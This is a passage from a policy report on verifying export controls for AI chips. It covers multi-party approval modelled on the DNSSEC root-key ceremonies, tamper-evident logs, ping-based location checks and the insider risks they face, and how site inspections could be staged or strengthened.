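| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

Letting any of five officers act alone is much worse than giving that power to only one, because the opponent can choose whichever officer is easiest to corrupt. Many ordinary office databases probably allow this. Requiring all five to approve makes forgery almost impossible, but it also lets any one officer block an action, which an opponent may want if the action is an order to investigate its own servers. The 3-of-5 rule protects well against both forgery and blocking.

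These percentages are the chance that the registry is compromised, not the share of entries that are false. Once the opponent controls three of the five officers, it can forge as many entries as it likes.

The arithmetic also holds only if each officer judges requests independently. If two of them sign whatever the first one sends, the risk of forgery under the 3-of-5 rule returns to 5%, and the three signatures make a forged record look more legitimate. Supervisors could test for this by submitting false requests and counting how many officers notice. Independence can also fail for deeper reasons, such as shared loyalties. A 1% chance of all five officers being compromised together would raise the risk of forgery from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

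### The internet's root-key ceremonies

Threshold approval has protected one of the internet's most important keys for years. The Domain Name System translates names, such as those in web addresses, into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The chain of signatures starts with a single root key, so a forger who had that key could undermine the whole chain. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in special hardware in guarded facilities in California and Virginia.

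Using the key requires three of seven "crypto officers", who come from separate organisations unaffiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that publishes the signed data. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets this rule and a stricter one for recovery. Backup copies of the root key are encrypted, and rebuilding the key that protects them takes five of seven shares, which outsiders also hold. The table suggests a possible reason for the different thresholds. Signing has to happen on schedule, and the 3-of-7 rule makes obstruction very unlikely. Recovery is rare, and anyone who could carry it out in secret would hold the root key itself, so the designers may have accepted a higher risk of obstruction in return for a much lower risk of theft.

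The crypto officers cannot sign anything by themselves. They hold keys to the safe-deposit boxes that contain their credentials, but other people control the safes and the computers. IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure* lists separate roles for a ceremony administrator, safe controllers, a system administrator and several witnesses. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes. The protection comes from who holds the cards and who is watching. This is sensible because a bribed official can give away a secret number without anyone noticing. Each holder of a recovery share must also prove once a year that they still have it.

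Outsiders can inspect the results. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to scripts, audit logs and photographs of the ceremonies, and to independent audit reports.

A registry could not hold a ceremony for every sale, but it could copy how the root-key operators work. They normally meet every three months and use the root key only to sign other keys, which Verisign then uses for everyday work. Each signature lasts at most 21 days. In a chip registry, outside officers could authorise the clerks' keys for short periods. A clerk's stolen key would then stop working fairly soon, even if nobody noticed the theft.

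A broken safe and the pandemic have disrupted the ceremonies, though. In February 2020, a safe failed the day before a ceremony. A locksmith spent two full working days drilling it open (The Register, 2020), and the organisers postponed the ceremony by about three days (Davies, 2020). Two months later, the pandemic stopped the outside officers from travelling. Without another ceremony, checks of DNSSEC signatures would have started failing in July (Domain Incite, 2020).

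The organisers responded by weakening the division of authority for a day. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) explains that four outsiders sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who acted in their place. The staff also prepared signatures for nine months instead of three. This was a reasonable decision, and the organisers announced it in advance. But an opponent could try to cause an emergency so that the normal rules are relaxed, and signatures made months early have to be guarded until they are due to be used. Today's policy requires the operators of both sets of keys, and their executives, to agree before anyone stockpiles signatures.

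Replacing a root key is also slow. ICANN published the current key in January 2025, began signing with it on 11 October 2026 and will revoke the previous one on 11 January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Two years is acceptable for planned maintenance, but a chip registry would need a much faster way to revoke keys after a breach.

### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

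Threshold approval controls what enters the registry, and an append-only log makes it possible to detect whether anyone has later altered or deleted an entry. The log relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two documents with the same one.

In a hash chain, the fingerprint stored with each entry depends on the entry itself and on the previous fingerprint:

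$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},e_i).$$

Each entry's fingerprint is calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing entry 500 changes fingerprint 500 and every later one. An administrator who controls the whole database can recalculate these in seconds, and will be caught only if someone else has kept a copy of one of the fingerprints they replaced. The chip designer, BIS, the host government and an independent auditor could each store the latest fingerprint every day. They would also need to compare their copies, since a dishonest administrator could show one history to BIS and another to a host government such as Malaysia's.

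A Merkle tree reduces the data needed to check an entry. It combines the fingerprints of entries in pairs, then combines the results the same way until one fingerprint covers every entry. To prove that an entry belongs to a tree of 1,048,576 entries, the registry supplies only 20 other fingerprints, about 640 bytes with a common hash function. An inspector in Malaysia could confirm the server's entry on a phone without seeing any other customer's records.

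Website certificates provide the main precedent. Browsers use them to check that a site is genuine. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and others. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs based on Merkle trees. Since 2018, Chrome has generally rejected new certificates that lack evidence that a log has accepted them. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

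That precedent only partly carries over to chips. A website's owner has reason to complain about a false certificate, but a buyer who is diverting chips will not complain about a false entry, so someone else must watch for them, such as the manufacturer or an earlier owner whose name is still on the record. Certificates are also public, while chip purchases are mostly confidential. A registry could publish only fingerprints of its entries, but serial numbers follow patterns, so outsiders could compute the fingerprints of likely entries and look for matches. Mixing a secret random value into each entry before fingerprinting it would prevent this.

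Protecting a log from later changes doesn't make its first entry true. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If so, the records were wrong about the customer before the chips left the factory. The Californian executive charged in October 2026 allegedly bought servers with false end-user documents. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, one shipment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China. An append-only log would have preserved the false documents unchanged, but it would also have kept a permanent record of who signed them and when, which could help a prosecutor later.

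### Checking the registry against outside data

The remedy for false entries is reconciliation, which means comparing the registry with data that its staff do not control. As in a shop's stock count, the number of chips received should equal the number still on site plus the number with a documented sale, return or scrapping, and any difference needs an explanation.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives figures from press investigations that allow this calculation for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 chips across the company's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

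That gap justifies an urgent investigation, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Some of the chips might have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. The gap could also be larger than it appears, if Nvidia counted any replicas. The Information has separately alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 chips to China, a claim Reuters could not verify, according to Outlook India. That is more than the imports counted here, so if the claim is right, many of the chips must have come through other companies or uncounted imports. With a registry, investigators could ask where 50,000 particular chips are, by serial number, instead of arguing about totals.

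The same approach works for a whole market. Epoch AI made one estimate of smuggling from chips that left legitimate supply chains and another from sales on China's grey market. Since a smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, the estimates should roughly agree. The medians were about 530,000 (range 180,000 to 1.6 million) and 700,000 (range 230,000 to 2.3 million) "H100-equivalents", a measure that counts a more powerful chip as several H100s. The medians are fairly close, but the ranges are so wide that quite different medians would also have been compatible. Some individual cases also contributed to both estimates, so they were not fully independent.

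Analysts can also use customs records to compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. If Malaysia reported $100 million of server exports to China and China reported $400 million of server imports from Malaysia (invented figures), the $300 million gap would need explaining. The explanation could be innocent, since import values often include freight and insurance, goods sent through Hong Kong may appear under a different partner, and the customs category for servers covers many machines without AI chips. A sudden rise in trade is also ambiguous. Taiwan's exports of computing systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. Malaysia was building data centres quickly at the time, so much of that equipment may have stayed there.

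Customs declarations can also be false, because smugglers write some of them. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian officers seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched trade data for openly named Nvidia chips and found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. At the illustrative price of $50,000 per chip, that is roughly 270 chips, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled in 2024 and 2025. A search by product name will mostly find careless smugglers, but other details in the paperwork can still help. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some of the high-value shipments lacked weights,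 freight costs or insurance values and had suspiciously round prices.

Electricity records are harder to fake, because the supplier owns the meter. If each working chip draws 1.5 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), including its share of the server and cooling, a site with 10,000 chips needs about 15 megawatts at full load. A site that never draws more than 3 megawatts cannot be running more than about 2,000 of them at full load. The owner may say that the rest are idle, which an inspector can check by asking to have them switched on. High consumption is weaker evidence that the chips are there, because older computers use electricity too.

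Factory output, customs data and power bills have different weaknesses, and an opponent would have to corrupt people in several organisations to make them all match a false registry. Comparing these records with the registry helps only if the people who do it do not report to the registry's managers, who would have a reason to explain discrepancies away.

### What divided authority costs

Collecting signatures alone takes little staff time. Suppose a registry tracks a million chips and 5% of them need a new entry each year. If each request covers a server with eight chips, that makes 6,250 requests. If three officers each spend ten minutes on every request, the work takes about 3,100 hours, or two full-time jobs. But ten minutes allows little more than a look at the form. Two hours per officer would allow a call to the landlord and a look at the lease, and would bring the total to 37,500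 hours, or about 23 jobs. The cost of that staff would still be small compared with the value of the chips. However, *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 election, doubted that BIS could enforce such a policy without more money, and BIS investigators were still overloaded in 2026.

Delay probably costs chip owners more than staff time costs the registry. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to give at least 30 days' notice before exporting American AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). If a chip rents for an illustrative $2 an hour, 30 idle days would lose the owner about $11,500 on an eight-chip server and $14.4 million on 10,000 chips. A registry could reduce these losses by approving transfers between known sites within a day or two and reserving long reviews for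 new buyers and risky destinations.

Repairs cannot wait even that long. If 3% of the chips at a 10,000-chip site fail each year, technicians replace almost one a day. They could install spares that the registry has already assigned to the site and confirm each swap within a week. But smugglers could then report a working chip as faulty and send it to China instead of the repair centre. The registry should therefore keep the old chip's entry open until the repair centre confirms that the chip has arrived, preferably by testing its secret key if it still works. If an unusual number of a site's supposedly faulty chips go missing on the way to repair, inspectors should visit the site.

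The registry also needs an emergency override, for instance to move servers out of a flooding building. One duty officer could approve moving a limited number of chips for 72 hours. The witnesses would be notified automatically, and a full review would follow. Honest officers would sometimes find the limit too low, but raising it would make the duty officer a better target for a bribe.

The loss of confidentiality may be the registry's hardest drawback to reduce. Competitors can infer a company's plans from its chip purchases, and its customers may have reasons for secrecy too. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, but industry insiders estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Operators who have relied on not having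 to disclose their customers will resist a registry in Washington, and host governments may refuse to cooperate with a registry they cannot read.

A single database at BIS would be quick to search and would make BIS clearly responsible for it, but the host government and the chip owners would have to trust BIS's staff. Giving complete copies to five organisations would make secret changes much harder, but it would also give thieves five places to steal from. If each copy had an independent 2% chance of theft in a year, five copies would raise the chance of a leak from 2% to almost 10%. The better compromise would be for BIS to hold the full database, each host government to hold the entries for its own territory, and all the witnesses to store the daily fingerprint. A thief who stole only the fingerprints would learn almost nothing about the customers, and an administrator who rewrote the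 database would still have to persuade every witness to replace its copy of the fingerprint.

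## Location checks: signals, keys and the people who hold them

A chip registry can list a server in Malaysia, but somebody still has to check that it is there. Ping-based location verification (PLV) does this remotely by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Apple's Find My, which locates lost phones, but PLV is far less precise. According to IAPS, such methods locate a device to within 10 to 1,000 km, whereas GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres. This is often good enough for export controls, because the authorities mainly want to know whether a chip is in China.

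### From reply time to distance

To begin the check, a landmark server (a trusted server at a known place) sends the chip a random number, called the challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key, which can confirm signatures but not produce them. Every challenge is new, so the chip's owner cannot reuse a recorded reply.

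If the round trip takes $t$ seconds and the signal travels at speed $c$, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d=\frac{ct}{2}.$$

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in empty space but only about 200,000 in optical fibre, so each millisecond (ms) of reply time allows for 100 km of distance. Here is what a landmark server in Singapore could conclude about the hypothetical eight-chip server in Malaysia:

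| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | Conclusion |
|---:|---:|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | Not in China |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | Not in China, but possibly in Indonesia or southern Vietnam |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Could be in Malaysia or southern China |

The nearest large part of China is Hainan, almost 2,000 km from Singapore. Even along a straight cable, a reply from there would take nearly 20 ms, so a chip that replies in 4 ms can't be in China. A 30 ms reply doesn't show that the chip is in China, since congestion or a roundabout route could delay a reply from Malaysia that long.

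Several landmark servers can narrow the area where a chip might be. Kuala Lumpur is about 315 km from Singapore. If a server in each city gets a reply from the chip in 2 ms, the chip is within 200 km of both, and the two circles overlap in a strip about 85 km wide and 250 km long. Most of that strip is southern Malaysia, with a piece of the Indonesian coast. Locations close to a restricted country are harder to verify. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side.

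An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it seem nearer. A chip in Shenzhen can't sign a random number before receiving it, and relaying the messages through a computer in Malaysia only lengthens the trip. This holds only if the chip's key is secure, because a computer with a copy of the key could sign the replies itself.

The landmark server also has to measure the delay itself. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia's system estimates location from delays in communication with servers that Nvidia runs. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* adds that software at the data centre collects the network delay, along with temperature and power readings, and sends them to Nvidia with the chip's signature. If any of the timing happens on the customer's machine,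 the customer could alter the result before the chip signs it, and the signature would confirm only which chip the figures came from, not whether they were true.

Regulators then have to choose what signal speed to assume. The physical limit for fibre is safer than the typical speed of internet traffic, even though it leaves more legitimately located chips unconfirmed. Ordinary traffic takes detours, and assuming an effective 100,000 km a second to allow for them would place a chip that replies in 20 ms within 1,000 km. But IAPS warns that an opponent could use dark fibre, which is private cable without the usual congestion and detours. Such a cable could carry a reply from Hainan in the same 20 ms. Radio links can be faster still. Allowing for them means using the speed of light in empty space, and then a reply has to reach Singapore within about 13 ms to exclude Hainan.

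### How PLV compares with other methods

CSET compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes PLV, GPS and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks around it. Only PLV and physical inspections met all of CSET's criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

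GPS is a weak check on a chip's location. IAPS puts the cost of faking a GPS signal at as little as $200, and the real signal may not reach the inside of a data centre. Internet addresses can also mislead. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports Lava's caution that a proxy could route traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere. A smuggler could also use a proxy outside China to hide chips that are inside it.

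The case for PLV over inspections is about cost. PLV did at least as well per dollar in every scenario that CSET simulated, and it scales better as companies deploy more chips. This is strong evidence for using PLV against ordinary smuggling, but it would be weaker evidence for using it against an opponent with stolen keys. That opponent could forge replies for thousands of chips with little more effort than for one, and the spending on pings would then produce false reassurance.

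CSET itself says that location checks have significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention. One is that a chip running on a closed network in Shenzhen doesn't reply, just like a chip sitting in a crate or a warehouse. A competent smuggler will use a closed network, so PLV will rarely produce a ping from China. It will mostly show that chips have stopped replying from their declared site, and someone will then have to find out why.

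### The people behind the signal

Companies that wanted to track chips used to have employees watch the production run and follow the crates to their destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this as expensive and prone to abuse. PLV needs no escorts, but it depends on the people who load keys into chips, sign firmware, run landmark servers and decide what a missed reply means.

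If a machine at the factory creates the keys and loads them, whoever runs the machine may be able to copy them. A better design has each chip create its own key pair and release only the public key. Somebody must still certify that each public key belongs to a real chip, and a dishonest employee with the certifying key could certify an ordinary computer in Malaysia as an AI chip. The manufacturer could prevent this by dividing custody of the certifying key among people from different organisations and requiring a minimum number of them to approve each use. Since they could not meet for every chip, they could authorise certificates in batches of 10,000. The registry would then compare the number of certificates with the number of chips that passed factory tests. The production line would sit idle whenever too few keyholders were available, so the manufacturer would want to authorise batches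 well ahead and would have to guard the unused certificates.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip. A chip accepts a new version only if it carries a signature made with the manufacturer's signing key. Somebody who controlled that key, or who slipped code into a version before colleagues signed it, could make chips give false replies to location checks. Reproducible builds are a safeguard against slipped-in code. Independent laboratories convert the same source code into firmware and should get a file identical to the released one, so any difference means somebody changed something between the source code and the release.

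Manufacturers would have to show the laboratories source code that they normally keep secret. The laboratories would also have to read it, because a malicious line in the source would appear in every copy of the firmware built from it. An employee with the signing key could still send a special version to a single customer. To stop that, chips could refuse any firmware that does not appear in a public append-only log, like the one proposed for the registry. Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' servers, which helps outsiders check the program but not the firmware underneath it.

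Thieves have taken Nvidia's signing keys before. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into the company's network and stole a large amount of data. It leaked some of the data, including two certificates and their keys, which Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Other criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia's software. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. In March Lapsus$ advertised for employees of telecoms, software and other companies who would sell access to their employers' networks.

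A criminal group with no known government behind it stole signing keys from Nvidia, the company whose keys PLV would depend on most. The adverts don't prove that an insider helped, and none of the stolen keys identified chips. The expired certificates are also a warning that chips need a reliable way to reject firmware signed with a withdrawn key. Chips on isolated networks may be the last to receive notice of a withdrawal.

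The operator of a landmark server could report a 4 ms reply that really took 25 ms, or lie about where the server is. Distant honest servers would not expose this. A server in Tokyo could show only that the chip was within several thousand kilometres, and a smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen could delay its replies to Tokyo until they fitted a declared site in Malaysia. Only another server near the declared site would reveal the lie, because it would never get a quick reply. Each large group of data centres therefore needs perhaps three landmark servers nearby, run by different operators, and at least two should have to confirm the location. With a single certified third party, as CSET recommends, an attacker would still need to corrupt only one organisation.

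Nvidia's present system puts most of these jobs inside one company. According to Nvidia's introduction to Fleet Intelligence, the chip signs a set of measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips in the Houston case.

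Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that a new chief compliance officer will answer to Nvidia's chief executive and board, while the chief security officer and a new vice-president for national security will answer to the chief executive. Jensen Huang holds that post again, having returned eleven days after resigning. Infobae cites Reuters as saying that giving one person so much power may raise corporate governance questions. A board committee created on 17 November will also oversee export controls, which helps. But if the people responsible for keys, firmware and servers all take orders from the same executive, pressure from whoever holds that post could be a common-cause failure, compromising all three at once.

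Deciding what a missed reply means takes the most judgement. In the first section's example, a bribed clerk closed the decisive query by writing "network maintenance". A regime could make that excuse harder to use by requiring operators to announce maintenance in advance. The software could also send the case to a reviewer in another office after a week of silence, and to an inspector after a month. The clerk could add an explanation but could not prevent either referral. If, for illustration, 1% of 1,000 sites reached the one-month limit each month, inspectors would have 120 extra visits a year. That is most of a year's work for one export control officer at the average rate estimated for fiscal 2025.

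### Identifying a chip without its key

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key, and safeguards at the factory would not prevent that. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising each chip by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing.

A fingerprinting program makes many parts of a chip race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and the program records that order as a fingerprint. A random number called a seed changes which threads race and how long they wait, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record a chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds before selling it. Later, a landmark server would send the chip an unused seed and compare both the fingerprint and the reply time with what it expected.

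Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds. They matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip, and 100% when they used the better of two runs. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure extends down to 98.5%, which would mean 150 mistakes in 10,000 checks. A larger population would also contain more chips that resemble one another. It is also not known whether the fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and temperature changes.

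The program's running time is also a problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the few milliseconds that separate Malaysia from China. An opponent who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough for a signal to travel to a chip 2,900 km away and back. Tee and Happel acknowledge that their protocol is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip quickly enough. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an opponent who has broken the known ones still has to worry about new ones.

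Recording the fingerprints would also take time. Using a new seed every day for five years would require 1,825 seeds. With eight recorded runs for each, as in the test, every chip would be busy for almost 12 hours before sale. Monthly checks would cut that to about 23 minutes. An employee could also steal and sell the manufacturer's database, which would contain the answers to every future challenge. Giving each landmark operator only the records for its own seeds would limit the damage. Fingerprints could be useful long before they are good enough to replace keys, because a computer with a copied key would also have to imitate the chip's fingerprint.

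### The objection that tracking adds vulnerabilities

Some critics think location features would do more harm than good. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The argument about feasibility is somewhat weaker now that Nvidia's software covers more than 100,000 chips. The argument about context is right, and better timing won't answer it, because PLV shows roughly where a chip is but not who is using it.

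The security objection is that any feature for monitoring chips gives attackers something new to attack. Lava, for example, discovered the B300s through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia monitoring tool. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the tool is meant for internal use but is often reachable from outside. The Vanguard USA reports that Lava found more than 12,000 chips this way, tied to nearly 300 organisations around the world. Lava also found a serious flaw, which Nvidia has since fixed, that let an outsider crash the monitoring without logging in. DCGM Exporter is not a location check, but a similar flaw in one would let an opponent stop honest data centres from reporting and hide among them.

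Supporters reply that PLV adds very little to the chip. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, the processors already contain the necessary key. The ping does not reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing. Nvidia describes its program as read-only, and Jacobs notes that it cannot disable a chip.

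CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. The passage it quotes is weaker. It says that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, so a company could still choose to add one. This gap matters because IAPS lists disabling or slowing chips as something regulators might later do when they cannot verify a location. A kill switch would make insiders much more dangerous, because someone who stole its keys could shut down legitimate data centres, whereas the keys to a read-only check would let them hide smuggled chips.

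The critics have a stronger case than the supporters about the software around the chip, but a weaker one about the ping itself. Nvidia's firmware keys would be worth stealing even if nobody tracked chips. A tracking regime can keep the added risk fairly small if it sends short signed messages, collects no data about customers' work and has no means of remote control.

### What the checks cost

The cost of servers is unlikely to be the main obstacle. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The first estimate is presumably for a smaller network. Even if the regime paid three independent operators $12.5 million a year each, tracking a million chips would cost $37.50 a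 year per chip. A demonstration on H100 chips used Google's cloud servers. Doing the same would save the regime money, but it would then have to trust Google's staff about where the servers were.

The main drawback of firmware updates is the time they take. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that companies could introduce location checks in as little as six months, while sceptics point out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. The shorter estimate is plausible if the key is already built into the chip. Owners would also have to take chips out of service to update them. At the illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, interrupting a 10,000-chip site for an hour would cost $20,000, and a faulty update could cost far more.

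Some data centres have no outside connection, to keep intruders out, and connecting them for PLV would weaken that protection. The owner could add a guarded gateway that passes only challenges and replies, but each millisecond of delay at the gateway would add 100 km to the possible distance. For isolated sites, the on-site audits that the House's draft bill allowed seem the better choice, although they cost more.

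IAPS notes that reply times can also change for innocent reasons, such as a new connection at the data centre or a shift in international routes. The landmark server can avoid many of these false alarms by sending 20 challenges and keeping only the fastest reply, because the distance limit holds for every reply. If congestion had an independent 50% chance of delaying each reply too much, the chance that it delayed all 20 would be about one in a million. Repeating the challenge gives a cheat no advantage, since no reply can travel faster than light. Repetition does not help when a damaged cable slows or stops all the replies.

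Customers' distrust is harder to measure. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Transformer reported a fear in 2025 that foreign buyers would turn to suppliers such as Huawei, though those suppliers' chips were still well behind in quality and scale at the time. IAPS and CAIS Action Fund argue, however, that location checks would let Washington approve more exports with fewer blanket restrictions. BIS could find out how much buyers mind tracking by offering faster licences for tracked chips and counting how many buyers accept.

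## Inspections: sampling, staged sites and dishonest inspectors

When chips stop replying to location checks, or are in storage where they cannot reply, someone has to visit the site. An inspector can check things that no remote signal can show, such as whether a crate contains a working server. But the inspector sees only what is there that day, and the company usually knows the date in advance.

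### From choosing a site to closing the file

In a BIS end-use check, export compliance specialists choose the shipments to check and later process the results, while export control officers visit the site. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) divides the work into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. The auditors examined checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Few of those checks can have involved AI chips, but the weaknesses the auditors found would matter just as much for chips.

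The specialists chose their targets by searching millions of shipping records, largely by hand. One looked at transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a formal risk assessment or recorded the analysis behind their choices. A corrupt specialist could therefore leave a friend's warehouse off the list every year, and nobody could later show that the choice was dishonest. It would be safer for software to draw some sites at random and add others automatically when something looks wrong. For example, CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* suggests requiring freight companies to tell BIS when a consignment has not arrived within a set time, so that BIS could make a spot check.

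After choosing a target, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges the visit. At the site, the officer tries to confirm that the goods are there and being used as intended, collects evidence and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the company is complying, "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 544 were rated favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

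A supervisor in the United States makes the final decision, often with little evidence. For 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, the case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they could not find even the officer's trip report. The specialists also sometimes left out photographs when they sent a case to the supervisor. A supervisor who reads only a summary cannot notice that the serial labels in the photographs look freshly glued.

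Some checks never happen. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed the 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024. Ninety-nine were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, mostly because a specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS's managers learned of this only from the auditors, because the case system cannot alert anyone to overdue checks.

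The auditors detected no fraud. BIS objected to the wording of their main finding but accepted both recommendations, which call for supervisors to follow each check from approval to closure. Until supervisors do this, a smuggler who bribes a specialist may not need a false report, because the specialist could leave the check open without anyone asking about it.

### How a staged site passes

A smuggler could send 200 servers from a warehouse to China and leave empty cases in their place. Two weeks' notice of an inspection would be enough to borrow some real servers from another site, put them at the front and copy the right serial labels onto the empty cases. If the inspector only compares the labels with the invoice and takes photographs, every number will match and the warehouse will pass. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly worked in much the same way.

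An inspection needs both very short notice and a power-on test. Short notice would make it hard for smugglers to borrow servers, but it would not expose empty cases that stand in the warehouse all year. A power-on test would expose the empty cases but not borrowed servers, which would work. If a regime adopts only one of these measures, smugglers will turn to the trick it misses.

In the power-on test, the inspector's own computer would challenge each chip in the server, as a landmark server does, and the registry would confirm that the keys belong to the serial number on the case. A short calculation would then show whether the chips run at their expected speed, which a small computer with copied keys could not match. Neither the host nor the inspector should choose which servers to test. Software could draw the sample after the inspector has arrived, when it is too late to move anything.

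This is difficult in warehouses. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the illustrative figure used for power bills, an eight-chip server needs 12 kilowatts at full load, and many warehouses have no suitable supply. The regime could require anyone who stores controlled chips to keep one test bench with enough power and cooling. That would burden honest distributors, though much less than a ban on storage.

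### Video and mail-in checks

Remote checks spare inspectors the journey. Avellar suggests video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, but warns that these are easier to stage than a physical visit, for instance with AI-generated video. A smuggler could also stage a tour without AI, by having a technician put the right labels on the racks in somebody else's data centre and film there.

The auditor can make this harder by checking the video against an independent signal. She could pick a server at random, ask the technician to unplug its network cable, and check that its chips then stop replying to location checks. A faked video would not stop the real chips from replying. However, an opponent who has copied the chips' keys already controls the computer that replies in their place, and could switch it off on cue, defeating both the location check and the video. Video is good enough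 to confirm that a low-risk operator has replaced a faulty board, but it should not be enough to close a serious alarm. Avellar would use location checks first and order a video or on-site inspection when they show an anomaly. The choice between the two should depend on how much the opponent would gain by faking the answer.

In a mail-in check, the owner sends selected hardware to the inspector. A laboratory can examine the hardware far more thoroughly than an inspector on site can, and may find altered firmware or a swapped board. But a mail-in check is a weak test of location, because the smuggler learns which servers the inspector wants and has time to fetch them. If 10% of a site's servers are in China and the inspector asks for 29, the smuggler needs to bring back only about three. Mail-in checks are also expensive for honest owners. At the illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per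 hour, two weeks without an eight-chip server costs about $5,400, or $156,000 for 29 servers.

CSET judged neither video nor mail-in inspections good enough by its criteria, which seems right when the opponent is determined. Both could still reduce inspectors' routine work and leave more time for visits.

### How many servers to test

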